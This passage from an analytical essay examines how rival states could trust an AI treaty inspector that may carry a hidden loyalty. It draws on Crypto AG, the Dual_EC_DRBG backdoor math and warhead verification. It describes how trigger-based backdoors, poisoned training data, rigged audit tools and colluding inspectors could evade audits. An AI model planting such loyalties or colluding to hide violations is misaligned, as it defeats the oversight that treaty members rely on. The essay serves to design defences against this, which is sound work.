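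The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes how Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked army signals specialists for help, and the specialists recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. They didn't get one until 1982, from a neighbouring state. A year later they concluded that they could neither prove nor conclusively refute the allegation. The circuit didn't quite match the user documentation, but that could have had an innocent cause.

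The specialists therefore had an insider's accusation, the names of the principals and a machine to examine, but still couldn't reach a conclusion. B's auditors could face the same problem when they examine the inspector's weights, though they would have more copies to experiment on.

The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had held a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the final report of May 1995 admitted that the police couldn't establish who owned Crypto AG. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993, but told the police it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company. It did this because it wanted to learn how the weak ciphers worked and read other countries' messages itself, which it later did with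 American consent. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that the service had no authority to put its own interests ahead of a criminal investigation.

According to the CIA's own history, as quoted in the Daily Herald, at least two and possibly five or six foreign countries could read the customers' messages. This is a bad precedent for a treaty that relies on a third state to vouch for the inspector, because the third state may find the backdoor and prefer to use it too.

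The BND sold its share of Crypto AG to the CIA at the end of 1993, according to the Swiss account, or in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum. The company's owners split it up in 2018. The secret lasted almost 50 years, until February 2020, when reporters from the Washington Post and from German and Swiss television revealed it after obtaining a 96-page internal CIA history and a German account of the operation.

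Switzerland seems to have kept its government's machines safe. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation attributes this to the state's ability to check the machines, and even influence their design, because the company built them in Switzerland. It adds that the ability to check a cipher is inseparable from the ability to break one. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Crypto AG's owners had agreed from the start that Switzerland could buy secure machines, so Swiss experts checking the company's machines had nothing to find. But the committee also says that Swiss experts found weaknesses in several types of device and repaired them. This suggests that B would need people who could build an inspector, and probably rig one, before it could audit A's.

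B is better off than Crypto AG's customers in one respect, because it knows that A built the inspector and can discount its verdicts. Those customers thought they were buying from a neutral Swiss firm. The Soviet Union and China, the most obvious targets, never bought the machines. The closer parallel to Crypto AG is an inspector from a company in a supposedly neutral country, when neither state knows who really owns the company.

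### Dual_EC_DRBG

Cryptographers found a possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, by reading its public specification. Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. The NSA contributed the generator to a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in June 2006.

The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A curve of this kind is a set of points that can be added together, and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. Writing x(·) for the first coordinate of a point, each round works like this:

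r = x(s·P)

output = x(r·Q), without its first 16 bits

next s = x(r·P)

Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, presented at a cryptography conference in August 2007, that there must be a number e for which e·Q = P. Someone who knows e can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover the point r·Q. Multiplying that point by e gives r·P, because e·(r·Q) = r·(e·Q) = r·P. The first coordinate of r·P is the generator's next state, so the attacker can predict everything the generator produces from then on, including secret keys. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, 32 bytes of output are enough for this attack.

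Nobody can feasibly calculate e from P and Q. But whoever chose the points could have picked e first and derived one point from the other, and the standard doesn't state where Q came from. Shumow and Ferguson had therefore proved that a master key exists and what it would open, but not that anybody holds it.

Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* reports that Certicom, a cryptography company, had already described the back door in patent applications and that the NSA knew of it by 2005. One application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard. The generator also had a small known bias and was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives in the same standard. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised against using it under any circumstances and said that NIST and the NSA needed to explain themselves.

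NIST nevertheless left the generator in the standard for another six years. RSA, a security company, had made it the default in its BSAFE software in 2004, according to Niederhagen's *Dual EC*. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA worked to weaken encryption standards and had put a back door into this one. NIST then recommended against using the generator (Route Fifty, *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013) and dropped it from a draft revision in April 2014. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator its default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

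The case against the NSA is strong, but nobody has published e for the standard's constants, and the public record doesn't show how the agency chose them. The designers could have avoided the doubt by deriving Q openly, for example from the hash of a published text. This is also a reason to let A and B jointly choose the random numbers for an inspector's training.

An outsider can also take over a back door that someone else planted. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in some of its firewalls, with its own Q. In 2012 somebody secretly replaced that Q in Juniper's code. The intruder could use the weakness already in the algorithm and didn't need to create a new one. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015. If A builds a code name into its inspector, a third state that breaks into A's systems could substitute its own code name, and A might not notice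 the change in its audits.

Shumow and Ferguson had only a few lines of mathematics to examine, and one unexplained constant stood out. An AI system used as an inspector has billions of unexplained constants, and the only way to establish where any of them came from is to repeat the training. Cryptographers have also shown that some kinds of model can hide a backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights.

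### One instrument, two suspicious parties

Warhead inspection more closely resembles the problem of A and B, because both sides know from the start that they don't trust each other. Suppose a treaty requires the host to dismantle nuclear warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds one. Measuring the radiation from the container can settle this, but the measurement also reveals secrets of the warhead's design, so the host can't let the inspector see it.

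Engineers designed the information barrier, a shielded box that holds a detector and a computer. The computer analyses radiation from the inspected item and shows only a green or a red light. The host must be sure that the box leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector must be sure that the light is correct, which they call authentication. A box built by the inspector's country could secretly store the measurement for somebody to collect later. If the host built the box, a hidden switch could turn the light green for a dummy.

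American laboratories built several such systems in the 1990s. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) used a high-resolution gamma-ray detector, which reveals more secret information about a warhead. Its computer had no permanent memory, so switching off the power erased the measurement. Sandia National Laboratories' TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) used a lower-resolution detector and compared each item with a template, a stored measurement of a genuine warhead. The template is secret and stays with the host, but the inspector can use a digital signature to check that nobody has altered it.

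If the host presents a dummy as the first reference item, the template will be made from that dummy, and every later dummy will match it. The inspector has to establish that the first item is genuine in some other way, perhaps by choosing a missile at random from a deployed unit. The parties to an AI treaty would have a harder version of this problem, because they would need to compare A's inspector with one that both accept as honest, and they have none.

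Both laboratories also kept the hardware simple, with few components and few functions, so that the other side could examine all of it. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University took this further in 2019 with a detector built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with roughly 3,500 transistors. The chip is simple enough to check under a microscope, and nobody in 1975 could have known that it would be used to inspect warheads, so nobody had a reason to rig it for that. Starting an AI inspector from an open model released before the treaty has a similar appeal, although nobody can examine a model the way they can examine such a simple chip.

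In joint development, the two sides design the equipment together, so neither has to accept a finished product from the other. Britain and Norway began doing this in 2007. They built a prototype barrier and rehearsed a dismantlement in Norway in 2009, using a radioactive cobalt source in place of the warhead's plutonium. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them, so the need to protect secrets was real, but the mistrust was mostly acted because the two countries are allies.

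### One unit to use and others to take apart

Someone could still tamper with a jointly designed box during assembly, so the parties can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the box that measured a real warhead because it may still contain secrets, so the inspector can never examine it afterwards.

Suppose the host builds ten boxes. The inspector picks one for use and dismantles five of the others, and dismantling always reveals tampering. The table shows the host's chances.

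| Boxes the host rigged | Chance that a rigged box is in use and nobody finds out | Chance that dismantling exposes the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The host's best chance of success is 10%, with a 50% risk of exposure. It can't do better because if it rigs a few boxes, the rigged ones probably won't be in use, and if it rigs them all, the inspector is certain to find one.

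The first half of this is trivial with software. B can have as many copies of A's inspector as it likes and use a fingerprint to confirm that they are identical. But a loyalty in the weights is in every copy, so A is always in the last row of the table. A's rigged inspector is certain to be in use, and B can catch it only by finding the loyalty when it takes a copy apart. If B's audit has a 30% chance of finding the loyalty, it will go undetected 70% of the time, however many copies B takes home.

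An engineer who dismantles a box can compare each part with an agreed design and ask what any extra part is for. Nobody specified what each weight in a neural network should be, so B has no such design to compare it with and can't tell an extra part from an ordinary one. Electronics are also becoming harder to check. Researchers have shown that a chipmaker can sabotage a circuit by altering the chemical make-up of its transistors, which adds no parts that an ordinary optical inspection could detect.

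Random selection might still be useful if the units weren't copies. A could train ten inspectors separately, and B could pick one at random for service and test the other nine however it liked, including by retraining them. If A planted a loyalty in only one, that inspector would have a 10% chance of being put into service. If A planted one in all ten and each audit had a 20% chance of finding it, nine independent audits would find at least one 87% of the time. But the audits wouldn't be independent, because a trick that fooled B's audit on the first model would probably fool it on the others, so the real figure could be close to 20%. Nobody has tried this, and it would cost ten trainings instead of one, which is affordable only for a small inspector.

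Randomly selecting and dismantling units still makes sense for the chips that run the inspector, since someone could have tampered with only some of them.

### What the warhead exercises achieved

In August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation that a barrier could confirm agreed properties of a classified plutonium component without revealing its other properties. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on similar equipment for checking surplus weapon material. In 2009 a Russian laboratory demonstrated a system of its own design to American specialists, using unclassified plutonium.

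These exercises showed that the measurement works and that the host can keep its secrets. Authentication remained harder, and the two countries never agreed on a chip that both trusted. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine. New START inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

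A hidden switch is also hard to rule out by testing the barrier on known samples. The barrier can give the right answer every time inspectors calibrate it with an ordinary plutonium source, because the switch responds only to a signal that the host supplies when it presents a dummy. A code name in A's records poses the same problem. Calibration does have an advantage over planted violations, because physics fixes the right answer, whereas A could dispute the right answer for much of what an AI inspector reads.

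### Who has inspected whom

States have mostly avoided depending on a rival's instruments. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, monitored each other's plants without having to trust results from the other side's equipment. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans also X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile.

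According to Uppsala University's figures, the parties rely on their own inspectors in 95% of two-party mechanisms, compared with about half of those in larger agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states in larger agreements turn to institutions partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and partly because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

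Institutions also carry out nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, though they account for only 21% of all the mechanisms. A party demands a challenge inspection because it suspects another party. Suspicion of the inspector does the most harm when one state is accusing another, so it makes sense that states prefer a neutral body for these inspections.

The two-party treaties also protected each side's own sensors. All ten clauses that forbid interference with "national technical means", such as spy satellites, are in two-party agreements, as are all seven bans on concealment. Each state could check inspectors' reports against data from instruments it had built and ran itself. B could do something similar with satellite images of A's data centres and estimates of their power use, though these reveal little about what the computers are working on.

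The dataset covers treaties from 1959 to 2015 and records their provisions, not how well any arrangement detected cheating. The two-party figures are also heavily influenced by the United States and the Soviet Union, which could both build every instrument they needed, unlike a state that can't build a capable AI inspector.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify several differences between these earlier cases and AI. Older inspections checked whether a substance or a missile was present, while an AI inspector would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Reducing its output to a red or green light doesn't remove that judgement. They also note that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold. Britain and Norway had years to work on a device that measured only one thing. An AI inspector that took as long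 to authenticate would probably be out of date before it was first used.

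## Who could audit the enforcer, and what can a regime do if no audit clears it?

Whoever tests A's inspector, searches its training data and watches its training will have interests too. None of the likely auditors combines full access, enough skill and no stake in the result. The parties may therefore end up using an inspector that nobody has fully cleared, and they would then need rules that limit what a disloyal inspector could do.

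### Five possible auditors

A knows the inspector best because A has its weights, data, logs and engineers, and A would be good at finding a loyalty that a third state had planted. But A would announce a clean result whether or not it had planted a loyalty of its own, so B can't learn from A's audit whether A planted one.

B has the strongest motive to audit the inspector. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms, which is some precedent for the access B would need. But B may also benefit from a bad result, because accusing the inspector is a convenient way out of the treaty if B regrets signing it. Other members should believe an accusation from B only if they can reproduce it, for example by adding the suspected trigger phrase to a planted violation and seeing the verdict change. A clean result from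 B is much more convincing, because B wanted to find a problem.

Several national agencies already test AI models, but they may not be neutral auditors. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that agencies in the US executive branch will look hard for loyalty to a company or a foreign state but have no such incentive to look for loyalty to the executive branch itself. The executive branch also has a lot of leverage over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control export licences for chips and enforce antitrust law. On this argument, nobody has to order a secret loyalty, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants.

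The commentary proposes that Congress give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body similarly protected from the president. Under a treaty, this would help against a loyalty to A's leader, which A's legislators have good reason to fear. It would help much less against a loyalty to A as a country, because the legislators may want A to win the AI race as much as the leader does. The commentary also suggests that regular outside audits would let a lab truthfully tell an official that nobody can insert a backdoor undetected. That claim wouldn't be true today, because audits have often missed planted loyalties in experiments.

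Banerjee and Aarne give the American government a large role in defence. They want intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, and private firms to test whether they can poison the companies' models. They list nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups as attackers, so the developer's own government is a defender. In the case of A and B, A's government is the main suspect.

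A private firm can offer an independent audit, but someone has to choose the firm, pay it and give it access to the model. Most outside auditors can only query a model, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that the team with so little access failed to find the hidden objective in the exercise by Marks and colleagues. A's government could also put pressure on a firm based in A. A and B could choose the firm together and appoint it for a fixed term, so that neither could threaten to replace it before the term ends.

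An international body could conduct audits itself, or it could check whether national regulators conduct them properly. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer the second approach because it protects more of their secrets. For the inspector, the body would then be certifying that A's own agency had audited it well, which brings back the conflict of interest. If the body audits the inspector directly, it will probably have to borrow experts from the few countries that can build such systems, and those experts will eventually return to their own countries.

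| Auditor | Access | Skill | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the builder | Everything | Highest | Would hide a loyalty it had planted |
| B, the rival | Whatever A concedes | High only if B could build an inspector itself | May gain from a false accusation |
| A's national agency | Probably good | High in a few countries | Works for the suspect |
| Private firm | Often only questions and answers | Varies | Depends on whoever hires it |
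| International body | Whatever the treaty grants | Mostly borrowed | Its experts have home governments |

The most promising arrangement is probably for B to search, because it has the motive, and for an international body to confirm what B finds, so that the result is credible to everyone else.

### What the rules of 2026 require

Published summaries of the audit rules that governments adopted or announced in 2026 show no requirement to test a model for hidden loyalties. The closest is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires an audit that could include such a test. It is the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the act and to assess its internal controls (Skadden,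 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

These are good rules about who audits and what they may see, but they do less to define what the auditor looks for. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. Hidden loyalties are not on the list. If a developer promised in its framework to test for them, the auditor would presumably check whether it had done so. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report,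 so outsiders might learn little from the audit anyway.

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. One sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and the other, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence (CIO Dive). A June version of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and violators could be removed from the registry, according to CalMatters. But the registry doesn't require anyone to be audited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as preparation in case the law required audits later, and MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step.

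President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the whole arrangement. They are also supposed to monitor their models' alignment, which could include checking for hidden loyalties, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) fairly asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai runs a company that sells such audits.

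The dialogue between the United States and China is the closest to the situation of A and B. In September the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither would test the other's models. They could use the exchange to compare ways of finding hidden loyalties, but each would then learn which methods its own models had to evade.

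### When the audit tools are models too

AI models did much of the auditing in the experiments described earlier. If B's audit tools came from A, they could be loyal to A as well. B could use another model to check the tools, but it would then need to check that model.

Harack and colleagues describe the same regress from the inspected party's side. A verifier could use secret tests to spy, for instance by checking whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, so the tests themselves need checking. They don't claim to solve this, but they suggest that several parties develop these checks separately and compare the results. They also suggest that a test's author declare its purpose and commit to its content before seeing how others will check it. The other side could then replace part of the test with an openly developed equivalent. If the results changed sharply, the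 declaration would probably be false.

B can avoid much of the regress because it can check a tool's discoveries without trusting the tool. Suppose a model from A searches the inspector and returns 40 phrases that might be triggers. B can add each phrase to some planted violations and count how the verdicts change, which takes a few lines of ordinary code. But if the model reports that it found nothing, B can only trust the report or not. B should therefore use search tools from several builders and follow up anything that any of them finds, because a rigged tool can omit a trigger but can't stop the others from reporting it.

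B could also test the tools on known cases by planting practice loyalties in copies of the inspector, some to A and some to B, and seeing which ones each tool finds. If a tool found 90% of the loyalties to B but only 40% of those to A, testing about a dozen of each would usually be enough to show the difference. The test wouldn't expose a tool that overlooks only the real loyalty, which could happen if A had given the tool and the inspector a shared signal.

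### Do defenders have the advantage?

In an essay separate from his work with Aarne, Banerjee argues that defending against secret loyalties is easier than defending against bad goals that arise by accident. Some of his five reasons are stronger than others when the builder is the suspect.

Planting a loyalty takes a procedure, and defenders can run the same procedure on their own models to learn what traces it leaves. They can't do this for goals that arise by accident, because there is no such procedure to copy. Banerjee claims only that copying the procedure might work, and if A planted a loyalty in the inspector, B would have to guess which procedure A used. Still, B could practise on exact copies if it had the inspector's weights. A must also have some way of confirming that the loyalty took hold, and B might be able to check the same thing.

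Defenders may also only need to monitor people. Banerjee expects attackers to have AI systems do the difficult technical work, so a person must tell an AI what to do in fairly plain language, and that message will be in a log. Checking the logs is a good defence for a company worried about its staff, but it doesn't help B, because A holds them.

Catching an attacker once can also stop them for good, since a company can fire and prosecute an engineer. Banerjee concedes that this works less well against states. If member B exposed member A, the treaty could bar A from building the next inspector. That would be a real penalty unless A were the only member able to build a good one.

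The remaining two advantages hold up better. The list of possible principals is short, which helps B even though B doesn't know the trigger. Models from different companies are also unlikely to have the same loyalties, so they can check each other's work. Banerjee thinks this cross-checking fails if one attacker gets into every company or if one company pulls far ahead of the rest, and he considers the latter more likely than not. For a treaty, cross-checking fails if B can't build a competent inspector. If B can, the two states don't have to agree on whose inspector to trust.

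### One inspector each

Suppose the audits are inconclusive, so treaty parties A and B each supply an inspector, and both inspectors read every sampled record. A's inspector is disloyal and recognises only 5% of the violations in A's records, while B's recognises 90%. The treaty needs a rule for combining their findings.

If either inspector may raise a finding, the pair misses a violation only when both miss it. That happens in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, so together they recognise 90.5%. If both must agree, they recognise 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, slightly less than A's disloyal inspector would alone. Harack and colleagues see the same problem in systems that let chips run only while several parties keep signing a licence, since requiring every signature gives each signatory a veto.

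But letting either inspector raise a finding also lets B's inspector accuse A falsely. Suppose A's inspector flags 1% of A's innocent records, and B's, being loyal to B, flags 10%. Adding a third inspector from a neutral builder would allow a majority rule. Suppose this inspector recognises 80% of violations and flags 1% of innocent records. The table shows the results for 5,000 of A's records, of which one in 1,000 shows a violation, assuming that the inspectors err independently.

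| Rule | Violations recognised | Chance of catching at least one | Innocent records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 90.5% | 99% | About 545 |
| Both of two | 4.5% | 20% | About 5 |
| Two of three | 73% | 97% | About 10 |

In the earlier example, cheating is worth the risk for A if the chance of detection is below 25%, so requiring both inspectors to agree makes cheating worthwhile again. The majority rule looks best, but it depends on the neutral builder being independent of A. If A secretly owned the builder, as the CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG, and the builder's inspector also recognised only 5% of A's violations, the three inspectors together would recognise about 9%.

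With only two inspectors, the treaty can let either one raise a finding that takes effect only after the evidence has been rechecked. An inspector that accused A of exceeding the cap would have to list the jobs concerned, and a short program could then match the records to their fingerprints and add up the computation. An inspector that accused A of forbidden research would have to identify the lines of code and the clause they broke, and people would judge whether it was right. A false accusation would then lead to an investigation of A but not a penalty.

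Harack and colleagues describe how people could do this without revealing much. Assessors would work in a neutral data centre that both sides monitor, see only the material that the inspected state has agreed to show them, and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation. Harack and colleagues think isolation would be unworkable in most situations, but would reserve it for a dispute that could otherwise end the treaty.

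Each recheck still opens one of A's files, so 545 rechecks would open many of them. The treaty could limit how many findings each side may pursue. Suppose B's inspector is honest and flags five real violations along with 50 innocent records. If B may pursue only 20 and picks at random, it has about a 91% chance of including at least one real violation. B could do better by starting with the clearest cases. If B used its allowance to pry into A's files instead, it would have less left for finding violations.

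### How two inspectors become one

These figures assume that the inspectors fail independently. Harack and colleagues also assume this when they multiply the chances of defeating two parallel checks, so that a cheat with a 20% chance of defeating one and a 5% chance of defeating the other has a 1% chance of defeating both.

If both inspectors are honest, overlap in their mistakes matters a lot. When each misses 10% of violations, the pair misses 1% if their errors are independent but 10% if they make the same errors. If A's inspector is disloyal, the overlap hardly matters, because that inspector contributes so little. The pair recognises between 90% and 95% of violations, however much their misses overlap. B has to protect its own inspector's 90% detection rate, which could fall without B noticing.

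Both inspectors are most likely to fail together because they share a base model. If B builds its inspector from an open model made in A and that model has a backdoor, both inspectors may pass any record that contains the trigger. B would have measured its 90% detection rate on planted violations without the trigger, so the rate would be accurate for those violations but wouldn't apply to the run that A wanted to hide.

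Pooled training records can do similar damage, because a few hundred poisoned records could teach both models the same exception. B might also save money by training its inspector on verdicts from A's, and it would then learn to pass whatever A's passes. A third state could give both models the same exception by planting text on public websites where both countries' developers collect training data. B's best protection is to start from its own base model and label its own data, even if the resulting inspector is somewhat worse.

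The inspectors, or their builders, could also collude. In the Consensus-1 story, AI systems that supposedly served rival states made a private bargain. The parties can make this harder by keeping the two inspectors from communicating and having each commit to its finding before the other's is revealed. These measures won't help if governments A and B both want to exceed the limit and each tells its inspector to overlook the other's violations. If each inspector recognised only 1% of violations, an audit of 5,000 records would have about a 9% chance of catching any, and the other members would be reassured to see two rivals agree. A treaty with ten members therefore needs at least one inspector from outside the pair.

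### Giving the enforcer less to do

A disloyal inspector can misuse only the decisions that the treaty leaves to it. Treaty drafters can leave it fewer decisions by choosing blunter limits that ordinary software can check. Harack and colleagues suggest, as one response to hidden capabilities, capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest that could plausibly be dangerous. A blunt limit also forbids some harmless work, and the parties would have to decide whether that is acceptable in exchange for relying less on the inspector's judgement.

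If the treaty presumes a record compliant unless the inspector objects, an inspector secretly loyal to A can shield A by doing nothing. The treaty could instead treat every record as unresolved until a fixed rule or a named person clears it, and limit the inspector to sorting unresolved records by urgency. A disloyal inspector could still rank A's forbidden run as least urgent, so people should also read a random sample of the low-ranked records.

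The inspector's findings shouldn't trigger penalties automatically. An unresolved finding could lead to a request for more records, then to a review by human assessors, and finally to a vote of the members. If the vote had to be unanimous, the accused state could block it. If one member could order a halt alone, it could shut down a rival's data centres. Requiring three votes out of five avoids both problems.

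A forbidden training run might finish before the vote, so the parties could allow a short emergency pause on the suspected cluster. A three-day pause on 100,000 chips would lose 7.2 million chip-hours, about a fifth of the loss from a two-week halt. The treaty could make the state that asked for the pause pay for it if the suspicion proved unfounded, which should discourage B from using pauses to delay A's permitted work.

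The inspector's authority should also expire on a fixed date unless the members vote to renew it, so that A has to persuade the others to keep an inspector B distrusts. Otherwise, B must persuade them to remove it, and A can defend it indefinitely by pointing out that nobody has proved anything. If inspectors from different builders take turns and reread stored records, B's inspector will eventually read whatever A's inspector has approved. A would then do best to cheat just after its own inspector took over, when the next rereading was furthest away. The members can reduce that advantage by choosing the changeover dates at random and not announcing them in advance.

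Expiry gives B leverage only if the treaty can keep going without the inspector. Otherwise the members will renew a suspect system because they have nothing else. The simplest fallback is for people to read a smaller sample. If they recognised 90% of violations and read 500 of A's records, they would have about a 36% chance of finding at least one violation, compared with 22% for the disloyal inspector reading 5,000. At two hours a record, which is only a guess, that is 1,000 hours of work, or about a month for six people. People could check job logs and short pieces of code this way. For a huge training dataset, they would have to rely on software to analyse it, and B would want to know who wrote that software.
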